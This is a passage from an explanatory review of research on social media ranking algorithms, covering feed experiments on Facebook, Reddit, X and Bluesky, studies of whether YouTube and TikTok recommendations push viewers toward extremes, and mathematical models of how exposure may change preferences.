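Stray and colleagues report that the new rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Average daily use was roughly 5.5, 1.8 and 3 minutes respectively, so the changes were between 7% and 11%. The team doesn't know why X differed.

These pooled figures may contain a mistake. The paper's supplement gives almost the same numbers for the two Jigsaw rankings alone as for all five rankings together, although the five had different effects. A simple average of the five separate estimates is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. These averages have the same signs as the pooled figures, but the increase on X is less than half as large. The separate estimates for X range from a loss of 0.51 minutes with Diverse Approval to a gain of 0.48 with Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic.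 A company could not assume from these results that a less divisive feed would keep people on its site.

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey and about 17,000 installed the extension. The analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week, of whom 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. People completed the later surveys at similar rates whichever feed they had, so dropout is unlikely to explain the effects. But the people who stayed may respond to a feed differently from those who dropped out within days.

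The extension also affected only a small part of what participants read. It worked in the Chrome browser on a computer, so participants still saw the platforms' ordinary rankings on their phones. The researchers accepted only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Even so, participants averaged about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in Chrome, while about half reported using social media for more than 90 minutes a day.

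The new rankings also ran for less than the full six months. The Jigsaw rankings began in early September and the others in October, so participants had used them for about three or four months by the final survey.

### Three feeds built for Bluesky

Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles X, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can control the whole ranking instead of adjusting a company's. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, each person had one of three feeds. The first was chronological, and the second ranked posts by predicted engagement. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", also used predicted engagement, but it moved political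 posts down if they were toxic or came from people who posted more than five times a day, and moved constructive political posts up.

After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological one, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from Brady's business school. The redesigned feed contained fewer toxic and political posts than the engagement feed. The researchers partly built the drop in toxicity into the feed, because the formula in the paper's supplement penalizes toxic political posts directly, although Brady told the magazine that the team had made no "top-down decision about content". In the peer reviews published with the paper, a referee made a similar point about the planned study, saying that comparing the feeds' contents was almost a check on whether the algorithm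 worked.

The supplement gives more detail on where the engagement feed's toxic posts came from. At its highest point in the study, the share of toxic posts was 15.8% among those selected for their popularity across Bluesky, compared with 10.0% among those from accounts the participant followed. Hardly any participants engaged with toxic posts. A small, active group can therefore push such posts into the feeds of many people who have shown no interest in them.

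Each week, participants estimated how common toxic posts were and how acceptable other users found them. The engagement feed made toxicity seem less normal, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Before the election, people with this feed estimated the share of toxic posts on Bluesky to be 3.75 points lower than people with the chronological feed did. They also rated other users' acceptance of toxic political posts 5.19 points lower on a 100-point scale. After the election, the difference in acceptance was about as large, but the difference in the estimated share was no longer significant. Brady suspects that toxic posts often start fights, and that readers take the fights as a sign of disapproval.

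The shift in the estimated share is small compared with the error people made with any feed. Before the election, even users of the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic posts by roughly 30 points. Their estimates of other users' acceptance were only about 2 points too high on average, while those of people with the engagement feed were about 3 points too low. The engagement feed did have one of the predicted effects, making its users think the two parties' supporters disliked each other more.

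Such beliefs about other people could change without the believer's own politics changing. Participants' dislike of the other party was only an exploratory outcome, and neither Kellogg Insight nor Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports a change in it. What participants posted, liked and shared did not change significantly, according to the university. The study might well have missed a change in attitudes, since fewer than 500 people per feed completed it. Another referee had warned that the planned experiment could detect effects of 0.10 standard deviations, but that feeds usually change attitudes by much less.

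After the election, people with the redesigned feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by contrast, the experience was slightly worse. One difference is that the Bluesky ranking mostly reweighted posts that were already candidates for the feed, while the two least pleasant rankings in the Challenge inserted political or news posts from outside people's feeds.

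### Small effects and large populations

In an older experiment, Levy (2021) asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing side (*Social media, news consumption, and polarization*). The table compares its result with those of the newer experiments and the earlier ones on X and Facebook.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Outcome | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
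| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts demoted for a week | Warmth toward the other party, 0–100 | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added for a week | Warmth toward the other party, 0–100 | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings, pooled | Affective polarization | −0.027 SD (−0.051 to −0.003) |
| Levy | Subscriptions to opposing news outlets | Affective polarization | −0.03 SD (–) |
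| Brady and colleagues | Engagement feed instead of chronological, before the election | Others' perceived acceptance of toxic posts, 100-point scale | −5.19 (–) |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed switched on for seven weeks | Conservative opinions on current issues | +0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21) |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Like-minded sources demoted for three months | Eight political attitudes | Seven within 0.03 SD of zero |

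The Challenge's result doesn't contradict the null results from Facebook in 2020. The Challenge team thinks its rankings worked because they differed from the changes Meta tested. That may be right, but Meta's changes could also have had an equally small effect that went undetected, since Nyhan and colleagues couldn't rule out an effect as small as 0.027 standard deviations.

A shift of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 49th percentile. But the average doesn't show how the change is spread across people. If the gap between the parties narrows by an average of 1.5 degrees, everyone may have moved by 1.5 degrees, or one person in ten may have moved by 15 and the rest not at all. Across millions of users, the second possibility would mean a substantial change for many people.

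Both teams express their results as years of rising polarization in the United States. Stray and colleagues equate 1.5 degrees with about two and a half years of increase at the average rate, and Piccardi and colleagues equate their effects with three years or slightly more. These comparisons give a sense of scale, but a new ranking that lowered hostility once would not necessarily slow the yearly rise. If polarization kept increasing at the same rate, a 1.5-degree drop would be undone in about two and a half years.

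The experiments so far show no sign that the effects of an algorithmic change compound, though the Challenge team's summary calls them permanent and "potentially compounding". A single week changed warmth toward the other party by about two degrees. If every week added as much, fifteen weeks would add thirty degrees, yet three or four months of the Challenge's rankings narrowed the gap by only about 1.5 degrees. The comparison is rough, because participants in the one-week study spent far more time on the altered feed, about 44 minutes a day. Still, the results fit an effect that soon levels off better than one that keeps growing.

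The effects of different rankings may not be additive either. The five separate estimates sum to 0.13 standard deviations, but a feed combining all five rankings would have to fit the posts they favour into the same few top places, and the rankings might influence the same people in the same way.

Stray and colleagues nonetheless expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. It would reach phones, less polarized users might share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. These effects are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. People could also learn to imitate the reasoning and compassion that the classifiers reward while still attacking the other side. Of the Bluesky posts that Jigsaw's software labelled constructive, it also labelled about 10% as moral outrage, typically because they made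 a reasoned argument and then added a line of condemnation.

Members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose feeds of this kind. It could show whether people keep using such a feed when nobody pays them to. Measuring the feed's effect on their attitudes would still require random assignment, because people who choose a less hostile feed may already be less hostile.

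## Whether YouTube recommendations lead viewers toward extremes

YouTube suggests what to watch next beside every video, so even a slight push in one direction could add up over dozens of clicks. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that this was happening. She wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to recommendations for white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

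The idea that YouTube recommendations lead viewers toward extremes is known as the rabbit hole hypothesis. It combines two claims. The first is that following recommendations takes viewers to more extreme videos than the ones they started with. The second is that watching those videos changes what viewers want to watch next. Either could be true without the other. YouTube might recommend increasingly extreme videos to people who watch them without changing their tastes, or people might develop a taste for extreme videos that friends sent them. If both claims are true, each video makes the viewer more willing to watch the more extreme one recommended next.

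A milder possibility is a filter bubble, in which the recommender offers more of what someone already watches but nothing more extreme. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, found that YouTube's recommendations fit this description better. When they followed real recommendations from extreme videos, the next videos were slightly more moderate.

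The main alternative to the rabbit hole hypothesis is user demand, the idea that people who watch extreme videos were already looking for them. Early research couldn't rule this out. An influential study by Ribeiro and colleagues found that people who commented on moderately radical channels were more likely to later comment on "alt-right" ones. Recommendations may have led them there, or their politics may already have been moving in that direction.

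### How viewers reach extremist channels

To tell these apart, researchers need to know both what YouTube recommended and what people watched. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) used a browser extension to record both for 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. It relied on scholars and other specialists to classify channels as mainstream, "alternative" or extremist. Only 15.4% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and 6.1% from an extremist one.

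The researchers counted a view as a rabbit hole event only if it met four conditions. Each row of the table adds one:

| Condition | Share of all video views | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person didn't subscribe to the channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
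| The person didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of the views of extremist videos, and the equivalent figure for alternative videos was 92.9%. About half of the views of these videos came directly from pages outside YouTube, such as social media sites and search engines, but so did about 41% of the views of other videos. A survey that many of the participants had taken in 2018 provides better evidence of user demand. Those who had expressed more hostility toward women spent far more time on alternative and extremist channels two years later.

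A subscription is weaker evidence of demand. Someone who discovered an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2018 and subscribed would count in 2020 as having sought it out, just as accounts that people discovered on X's ranked feed stayed in their chronological feeds. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. They also found that YouTube often recommended more extremist videos to people already watching one, with 41.1% of the recommendations beside an extremist video being for others.

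### Bots that copy real viewers

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's own choices more directly. They took real viewing histories from a panel of American computer users and had four bots, each logged in to its own account, watch the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had really watched. The other three picked from YouTube's recommendations instead. One took the top sidebar suggestion, one a random sidebar suggestion, and one a random homepage suggestion.

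The researchers scored each video by the politics of its channel, with zero as the centre and positive scores for the right, and subtracted one path from the other:

user preference = average score of the real path − average score of the recommendation-only path

Suppose a viewer's real path averages 0.20, which is far right on this scale, and the bot that takes the top suggestion averages 0.08. Someone who audited only the bot would see that the recommendations leaned right and might blame YouTube. Someone who studied only viewing histories would see the 0.20 but couldn't tell how much of it came from recommendations. Subtracting the bot's average from the viewer's gives 0.12, so this viewer went further right than YouTube's suggestions alone would have taken them. If the bot had averaged 0.26, the difference would be −0.06, and the recommendations would have been more extreme than the viewer's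 real path.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran this experiment on 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels. On average, all three ways of following recommendations led to less partisan videos than the real viewers had watched. The difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. For people who watched centrist news, both the videos they chose and the videos reached by following recommendations stayed near the centre, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that YouTube leads ordinary viewers toward extremes.

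They also tested how quickly YouTube responds when someone changes their habits. Bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching videos from a centrist's history. Far-right videos almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

The subtraction is less reliable for the claim about people because a real viewing history probably includes many videos that YouTube recommended. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, the formula would count that taste as the user's own preference. It would do the same if the viewer always picked the most extreme suggestion on the page. When one suggestion in 30 is extreme, a bot choosing at random will seldom click on it, while an interested viewer may click every time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 didn't push passive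 viewers toward extremes, but weaker evidence about whether the recommender helped willing viewers go further.

Other audits have been less favourable to YouTube. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that the system directs right-wing users to extreme content. But they found that the videos became only slightly more extreme as the accounts kept following recommendations.

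### Experiments on an imitation of YouTube

Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations lead viewers toward extremes by building a website that looked like YouTube, with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments.

In the first three, participants answered questions about the issue and came back a week later to watch up to five videos. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. Three of the four were from the same side as the video they had just watched if the algorithm was "slanted", and two were if it was "balanced". The average session lasted 23 minutes, and the final analysis covered 6,044 people.

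The slanted algorithm raised the share of like-minded videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and the share that conservatives chose by 12. These increases don't require any change in taste, because picking at random would also have raised the share by about 12 points. A random first pick has a 75% chance of matching the starting side. The chance falls to 62.5%, 56.3% and 53.1% over the next three picks, because anyone who picks the one opposing video is shown three more opposing videos next. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% for the balanced algorithm.

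Slanted recommendations hardly changed viewers' attitudes. Liu and colleagues scored opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and each experiment could reliably detect an average shift of 0.02 to 0.04. The recommendations had a significant effect on policy opinions in only two comparisons, both in the larger minimum-wage experiment. Conservatives' scores rose by 0.03, and the scores of moderates who started with a conservative video rose by 0.05. The other minimum-wage experiment, which recruited participants from a different source, reproduced neither result.

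The treatment was mild, since a 12-point difference over four choices is about half a video per person. The two groups watched rather similar sets of videos, so a large difference in their opinions would have been surprising.

The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment and tested the rabbit hole hypothesis more directly. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme sequence had no detectable effect on their opinions compared with the constant one. Whether the videos were liberal or conservative did affect moderates' opinions, so the survey could detect persuasion. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new.

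None of this directly measures whether people came to want more extreme videos, because participants in the fourth experiment didn't choose what to watch. The balanced algorithm provides a small test of a related question, since it let moderates choose from two conservative and two liberal videos after watching their first. Whether that first video was conservative or liberal made no detectable difference to their choices. But they had watched only one video, and participants were only somewhat better than chance at guessing a video's politics from its preview.

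Liu and colleagues defend the length of their experiments by noting that many studies have changed opinions with much less exposure. The median in the comparable experiments they reviewed was 101 seconds. This fairly answers the objection that 23 minutes is too short to persuade anyone, but it doesn't address changes that need months of repetition, which Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out. The recommendations in their experiments also weren't based on each participant's own viewing history, as YouTube's often are.

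### Earlier viewers and rare viewers

YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, before any of these studies collected their data. According to Chen and colleagues, the company said the changes had cut the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" through recommendations by 50%, and later reported a 70% fall for recommendations from channels that viewers didn't subscribe to. If those figures are right, the old system was responsible for at least twice as much of this viewing. Tufekci may have described that system accurately, and it may have led some people toward extremes before anyone was measuring. Nobody outside the company can rerun it to check.

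The experiments could also have missed large changes in a few people. If one viewer in 100 moved halfway across Liu and colleagues' opinion scale and the rest didn't move, the average would shift by 0.005, far too little to detect. In Chen and colleagues' data, an even smaller share of participants, 0.6%, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. At that rate, Liu and colleagues' largest experiment would have included about 16 such people, spread over several groups.

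About 1% of participants in Chen and colleagues' study (confidence interval 0.3% to 1.8%) had at least one rabbit hole event that ended at an extremist video. Across YouTube's more than 250 million American users, that range would be roughly 750,000 to 4.5 million people in less than half a year, though watching one such video is very different from adopting its views.

### Months of viewing

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies*, followed people for longer. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how strongly they would support groups that broke the law or used violence for causes they agreed with. They compared the YouTube histories of 52 people whose answers had become much more extreme with those of 286 whose answers had changed little. The videos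 the first group watched contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance.

This fits the rabbit hole hypothesis, but the trend over the year doesn't. Angry language fell by about 30% in the videos watched by people who became more extreme and rose by 11% in the videos watched by the others, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The data also don't show which videos YouTube recommended, and angry people may just prefer angry videos.

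In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues give randomized evidence that months of viewing can change opinions. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and encouraged some to follow five progressive-minded creators and others to follow five non-political creators from August to December 2024. The most effective encouragement was a quiz every two weeks that paid $20 for correct answers, which led people to watch 11 to 15 videos by each creator. Around the election, the policy views of quiz-takers assigned progressive creators were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of quiz-takers assigned non-political creators.

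Part of that gap arose because the people with non-political creators became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think the quizzes caused this by leading these people to spend more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well there. If so, the shift would be an effect of the wider feed, which the experiment wasn't designed to isolate.

People also kept watching the progressive creators after the payments stopped, though this doesn't necessarily mean their tastes had changed. The experiment is better evidence for the claim about people than Liu and colleagues' short sessions, but it didn't test the claim about recommendations, because the researchers chose the creators.

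### TikTok's test accounts and its users

TikTok relies on recommendations even more than YouTube does, and most audits of it still use only automated accounts. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 such accounts for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. After an account had watched a batch of partisan videos, TikTok immediately recommended many more political ones. Over the next six days the share of political videos fell, whereas a rabbit hole should have made it rise. It still stayed above the level for accounts with no political history.

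For *Normalizing toxicity* (2025), Regehr, Shaughnessy and colleagues interviewed 10 young people who had engaged with misogynistic material online, invented four typical users based on the interviews, and watched TikTok as each of them for an hour a day. Misogynistic content rose fourfold after five days. But the invented users had interests such as male victimhood, and the researchers watched a video in full only if it suited the user, so the test built in a demand for this kind of material. The interviews don't show what happens to ordinary viewers either, because the researchers recruited mainly through private online groups where people already shared such content.

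According to the review *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (2026), Griffiths and colleagues analysed more than a million videos using TikTok data donated by real users. They found that TikTok showed users with eating disorders disproportionately more videos about dieting, exercise and appearance, and more that promoted eating disorders. Likes didn't explain the difference. Those users may still have lingered on such videos, which TikTok also counts as interest, so the finding doesn't show that the recommendations went against their behaviour or caused their illness.

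But who started the pattern may matter little to someone trying to recover. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) made copies of TikTok accounts with identical histories and had some of them reject videos on a topic, such as fitness, before watching them again. Rejecting the videos reduced their number, but the topic often took over the feeds again when the accounts resumed watching. The accounts were programmed, and nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment on people who want to stop.

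## Models of preferences that move with exposure

Experiments on recommenders have mostly measured clicks, viewing and opinions, and few could show whether exposure changes what people want. Researchers have more often studied that question with mathematical models, in which they assume how exposure changes taste and derive the consequences. Some of the results are theorems, which must hold if the assumptions do. Others come from simulations, which compute the consequences for particular numbers. Neither is a measurement of real people, so neither can show that anyone's taste has changed.

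### A taste that follows the feed

Suppose a feed covers only two topics, A and B. Let p be a person's taste for A, from 0 (wants only B) to 1 (wants only A). In each round, the taste moves a fraction h of the way toward the share of A in the feed:

p′ = (1 − h) × p + h × share

Suppose someone starts with p = 0.6, and h = 0.1. If the feed shows only A, the share is 1, and the first round moves the taste to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. After ten rounds the taste is about 0.86. If the feed shows an even mix instead, the taste falls to about 0.53 after ten rounds.

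The even mix therefore also moves the user, though less than the one-sided feed because it is closer to their initial taste. If it continues, they will end up at 0.5. Only a feed with 60% A would leave them unchanged, and a recommender could not choose that share without first measuring their taste.

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) used the same rule for any number of topics. They based it on mere exposure, the psychological finding that people tend to like things more as they become familiar. In a 1968 university course, for example, students were at first hostile to a person who attended inside a black bag, but later became friendly. They caution that their rule doesn't distinguish between seeing a post in a feed and reading it. They didn't test the rule on recommender data, and the value of 0.1 used here is invented.

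### Learning from clicks on its own choices

A real recommender has to estimate p from clicks, and people can click only on what it shows them. Suppose the person's taste stays fixed at 0.6, so they click on 60% of the A posts they see and 40% of the B posts. The feed starts with an even mix, then sets the share of A in each round to A's share of the previous round's clicks.

In the first round, A gets 60% of the clicks, which matches the person's taste. In the second round, 60% of the feed is A, so for each post shown, A gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 clicks and B gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A's share of clicks rises to 69%. By the tenth round, 97% of the feed is A, although the person's taste hasn't changed. Dividing each topic's clicks by the number of times the feed showed it would fix the error, because that gives 60% and 40% in every round.

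If the taste also follows the feed, the error changes the person as well. The table compares four feeds for someone who starts at 0.6, with h = 0.1:

| Share of A in the feed | Taste after ten rounds | Taste in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| All A | 0.86 | 1 |
| Even mix | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Always 60% | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| A's share of the previous round's clicks | 0.77 | 1 |

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated recommenders that learn from choices they have influenced. The 100 simulated users had fixed tastes. In each round, every user chose one item, favouring those they expected to like and those near the top of the recommender's list. Some recommenders learned from these choices once, while others relearned every round from all choices so far.

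The researchers then paired each user with the user the recommender treated as most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Two users with ten items each, five of them in common, would score 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. The researchers compared these scores with those under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes, since people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items anyway.

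With a single round of learning, users became slightly too alike but soon returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated learning, every recommender except one that ordered items at random made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. This excess similarity kept growing but did not make users any happier with their choices. Users who benefited less from the system also tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbour's. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence reduced the problem.

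This simulation shows changes only in behaviour, because the users' tastes were fixed. It doesn't conflict with the Spotify experiment, in which personalization made listeners less alike, because the two used different baselines. Spotify's comparison group saw podcasts popular with their demographic group, while Chaney and colleagues compared each recommender with an ideal one. In another simulation, reported in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), repeated rounds of recommendation changed users' profiles and made groups of users more alike. A profile is a system's record of what someone likes, so it can change even if the person's tastes don't.

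Learning from clicks can also leave a recommender stuck with a wrong estimate of what a user likes. Luo and colleagues built a model to explain why the bedtime campaign on a Chinese video app had lasting effects. In it, the recommender initially underestimates how much some users like celebrity videos. It shows them few such videos and so gets little evidence that it is wrong, until the campaign puts celebrities in their feeds.

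### Interests that keep growing

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked when a person's interest in an item would keep moving away from where it started. They measured interest, μ, on a scale with no top or bottom, and defined two kinds of degeneracy:

weak: lim sup |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞

strong: lim |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞

Here μ₀ is the starting interest and μₜ is the interest after t rounds. Under weak degeneracy, interest eventually moves more than any given distance from μ₀, but it may come back in between. Under strong degeneracy, it eventually stays beyond any given distance.

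Their first theorem covers an item that the recommender never stops showing. If there is a level of interest above which a further rise is always possible and below which a further fall is always possible, then, given a technical continuity condition, the interest will almost surely be weakly degenerate. This is because a chance run of rises or falls can carry interest out of any fixed range, and with endless rounds such a run is bound to happen. Strong degeneracy also requires a limit on the size of each step and an average push outward that doesn't fade when interest is extreme.

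In the two-topic example, the push fades because each step is a tenth of the remaining gap. Jiang and colleagues' formula for rules of this type confirms that the taste settles at the share shown. They also extend their definition to scales with two ends and count approaching either end as degeneracy. By that standard, a feed showing only A is degenerate, but an even mix isn't.

The researchers also simulated five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100. With four of them, both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. Even random recommendations made interests drift, though much more slowly. Adding a little randomness to a recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's interests sped up the drift, because the recommender sometimes found items that the user came to like faster than the current favourites. Larger amounts of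 randomness slowed the drift again. The most effective remedies were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items, so that the system didn't have to keep showing the same ones.

Curmei and colleagues object that nobody develops unlimited interest in one kind of content. The version of the model in which interest has a minimum and a maximum partly addresses this objection, since interest can approach the maximum without becoming infinite. But it doesn't establish whether clicking on something keeps strengthening a person's interest in it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't observe interests directly and would need a good substitute measure.

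Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, made a different assumption, that people move toward things they like and away from things they dislike. They represented a person's taste, p, and each item, q, as arrows of length 1. The affinity between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After the person consumes an item, the new taste is:

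p′ = p + η × affinity × q, rescaled to length 1

where η sets the size of the step. If the recommender repeats one item forever, their theorem says that the taste will converge on that item if the person liked it at all to begin with, and on its exact opposite if they disliked it. With η = 0.1, ten showings raise an affinity of 0.5 to about 0.83, while an affinity of −0.5 falls to about −0.83.

Pleasing a user is therefore almost trivial in this model, because any item they mildly like will become a favourite if the recommender repeats it often enough. If each person keeps getting the item closest to their taste, everyone near that item ends up with the same taste, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". This is stronger than the homogenization Chaney and colleagues describe, because people's preferences converge as well as their choices.

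They also proved that a suitable random mix of items can, with high probability, keep a person's taste close to where it started, while repeating the closest item cannot. The mix is similar to the 60% feed in the two-topic example. The proof assumes that the items are varied enough and that each new recommendation affects the person less than the one before.

### Predictions that change what they predict

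When a recommender predicts that someone likes A and shows them more of it, the prediction can change their taste. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Its everyday example is a bank that predicts a borrower will default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed the subject that the paper introduced.

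In ordinary machine learning, a model θ should have the smallest average error on a fixed set of outcomes. In performative prediction, the outcomes depend on which model is in use, so the theory writes their distribution as D(θ). A model is performatively stable if it has the smallest error on the outcomes that it brings about itself:

θ* = the θ with the smallest average error on outcomes from D(θ*)

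Retraining a stable model on new data would leave it unchanged. The theory assumes that using the same model twice gives the same outcomes, so it doesn't directly apply while a taste is still changing. But it does apply to the two-topic example if each retraining waits until the taste has settled at the share shown.

Let θ be the predicted taste for A, and suppose the recommender shows only the topic it predicts the person prefers. If θ = 1, the feed contains only A, and the person's taste for A eventually reaches 1, so the prediction comes true. If θ = 0, the feed contains only B, and the person's taste for A eventually falls to 0, so that prediction also comes true. Both predictions are stable for the same person, whose taste for A started at 0.6.

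If the share of A in the feed equals the prediction θ, every prediction is stable. A recommender that wrongly starts at 0.8 will show 80% A until the person's taste really is 0.8. If a fifth of the feed is instead always an even mix and the rest follows the prediction, the share of A is 0.8 × θ + 0.1, and the only stable prediction is 0.5. Starting from 0.6, repeated retraining gives 0.58, 0.564 and so on toward 0.5.

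This agrees with the main theorem in *Performative Prediction*, which guarantees that retraining converges on a single stable point if outcomes aren't too sensitive to predictions. When the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the outcome must move less than the prediction does. In the feed with the fixed even mix, the outcome moves 0.8 times as far. But stability shows only that the predictions are accurate, and here they became accurate after the person's taste had moved from 0.6 to 0.5.

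The prediction with the lowest average error need not be stable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends slightly on the forecast. In a version with invented numbers, the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is about 72.2%, which matches the chance of heads it produces. A forecast of 75% produces heads only 72.5% of the time, but its average squared error is slightly smaller because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

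Some problems have no stable prediction. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so with each retraining the prediction switches between 1 and 0 forever. A recommender would switch back and forth in a similar way if its user quickly tired of whatever filled their feed.

### Familiarity, boredom and backlash

In the two-topic example, replacing familiarity with boredom reverses the result. The table shows what happens to two people after ten rounds of nothing but A under four assumptions about psychology, again with h = 0.1:

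| Each round, taste moves a tenth of the way toward | Person who starts at 0.6 | Person who starts at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the feed shows (familiarity) | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| What the feed leaves out (boredom) | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| A if they already prefer it, B if they don't (backlash) | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Their own starting taste (adaptation) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The same feed makes two people more alike if they mainly grow to like what is familiar, but drives them apart if they react against what they dislike. Dean and Morgenstern's model assumes a version of this backlash. Earlier theorists had shown that such a rule can split a population into two camps even if everyone sees the same content, so polarization in these models does not require personalization.

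Laboratory measurements support more than one row of the table. In an experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, people saw pictures of invented products with different proportions. Each additional exposure raised their rating of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the researchers drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In a study of music, however, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between the ten-second and one-minute marks. Among other people, enjoyment of paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings.

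These experiments were short, and enjoying a song less after a minute isn't the same as losing interest in its genre. People may also get bored of a particular song while familiarity makes them like that style of music more, and a model with a single number for taste can't represent both changes.

Curmei and colleagues also simulated people who come to like content that is better than they expected and dislike content that is worse. When the recommender always chose the current favourite, interest in it rose until expectations caught up. A slight disappointment then started a downward spiral into boredom, and eventually a new interest took over. The researchers knew of no psychological evidence for such cycles, so they may be an artifact of the equation.

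Experiments on political content give some reason to doubt that backlash is the usual response. When Levy had Facebook users subscribe to news outlets from the opposing side, their affective polarization fell slightly. But this is weak evidence about tastes, because people can feel warmer toward a party without wanting to read more news from its side.

### Users who affect one another

Most of these models follow one person at a time, but *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) simulated 10,000 people whose opinions depended on both recommendations and one another. When people responded to drifting opinions by clicking less, the recommender had less direct influence on them. Their opinions still didn't return to where they started, because the rest of the population kept influencing them. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026)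 modeled people whose reaction to a recommendation depends on how well it fits their existing beliefs. It showed that sending everyone the same recommendation can lead to two stable outcomes, so a campaign may have consequences its designers didn't intend.

People also affect one another through popularity rankings, even if nobody's beliefs change. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models users who choose among news items at varying distances from the truth. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a like or share adds a further η. Popular items rise in the ranking, where more people click on them. Users like or share only items close to their own view, and those with extreme views do so more often.

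Suppose a moderate article gets 100 clicks and 5 shares, while an extreme one gets 70 clicks and 20 shares. If shares carry no weight, the moderate article leads by 100 to 70. If η is 5, so that each share counts as much as five clicks, the extreme article leads by 170 to 125 and will attract more of the next readers' clicks.

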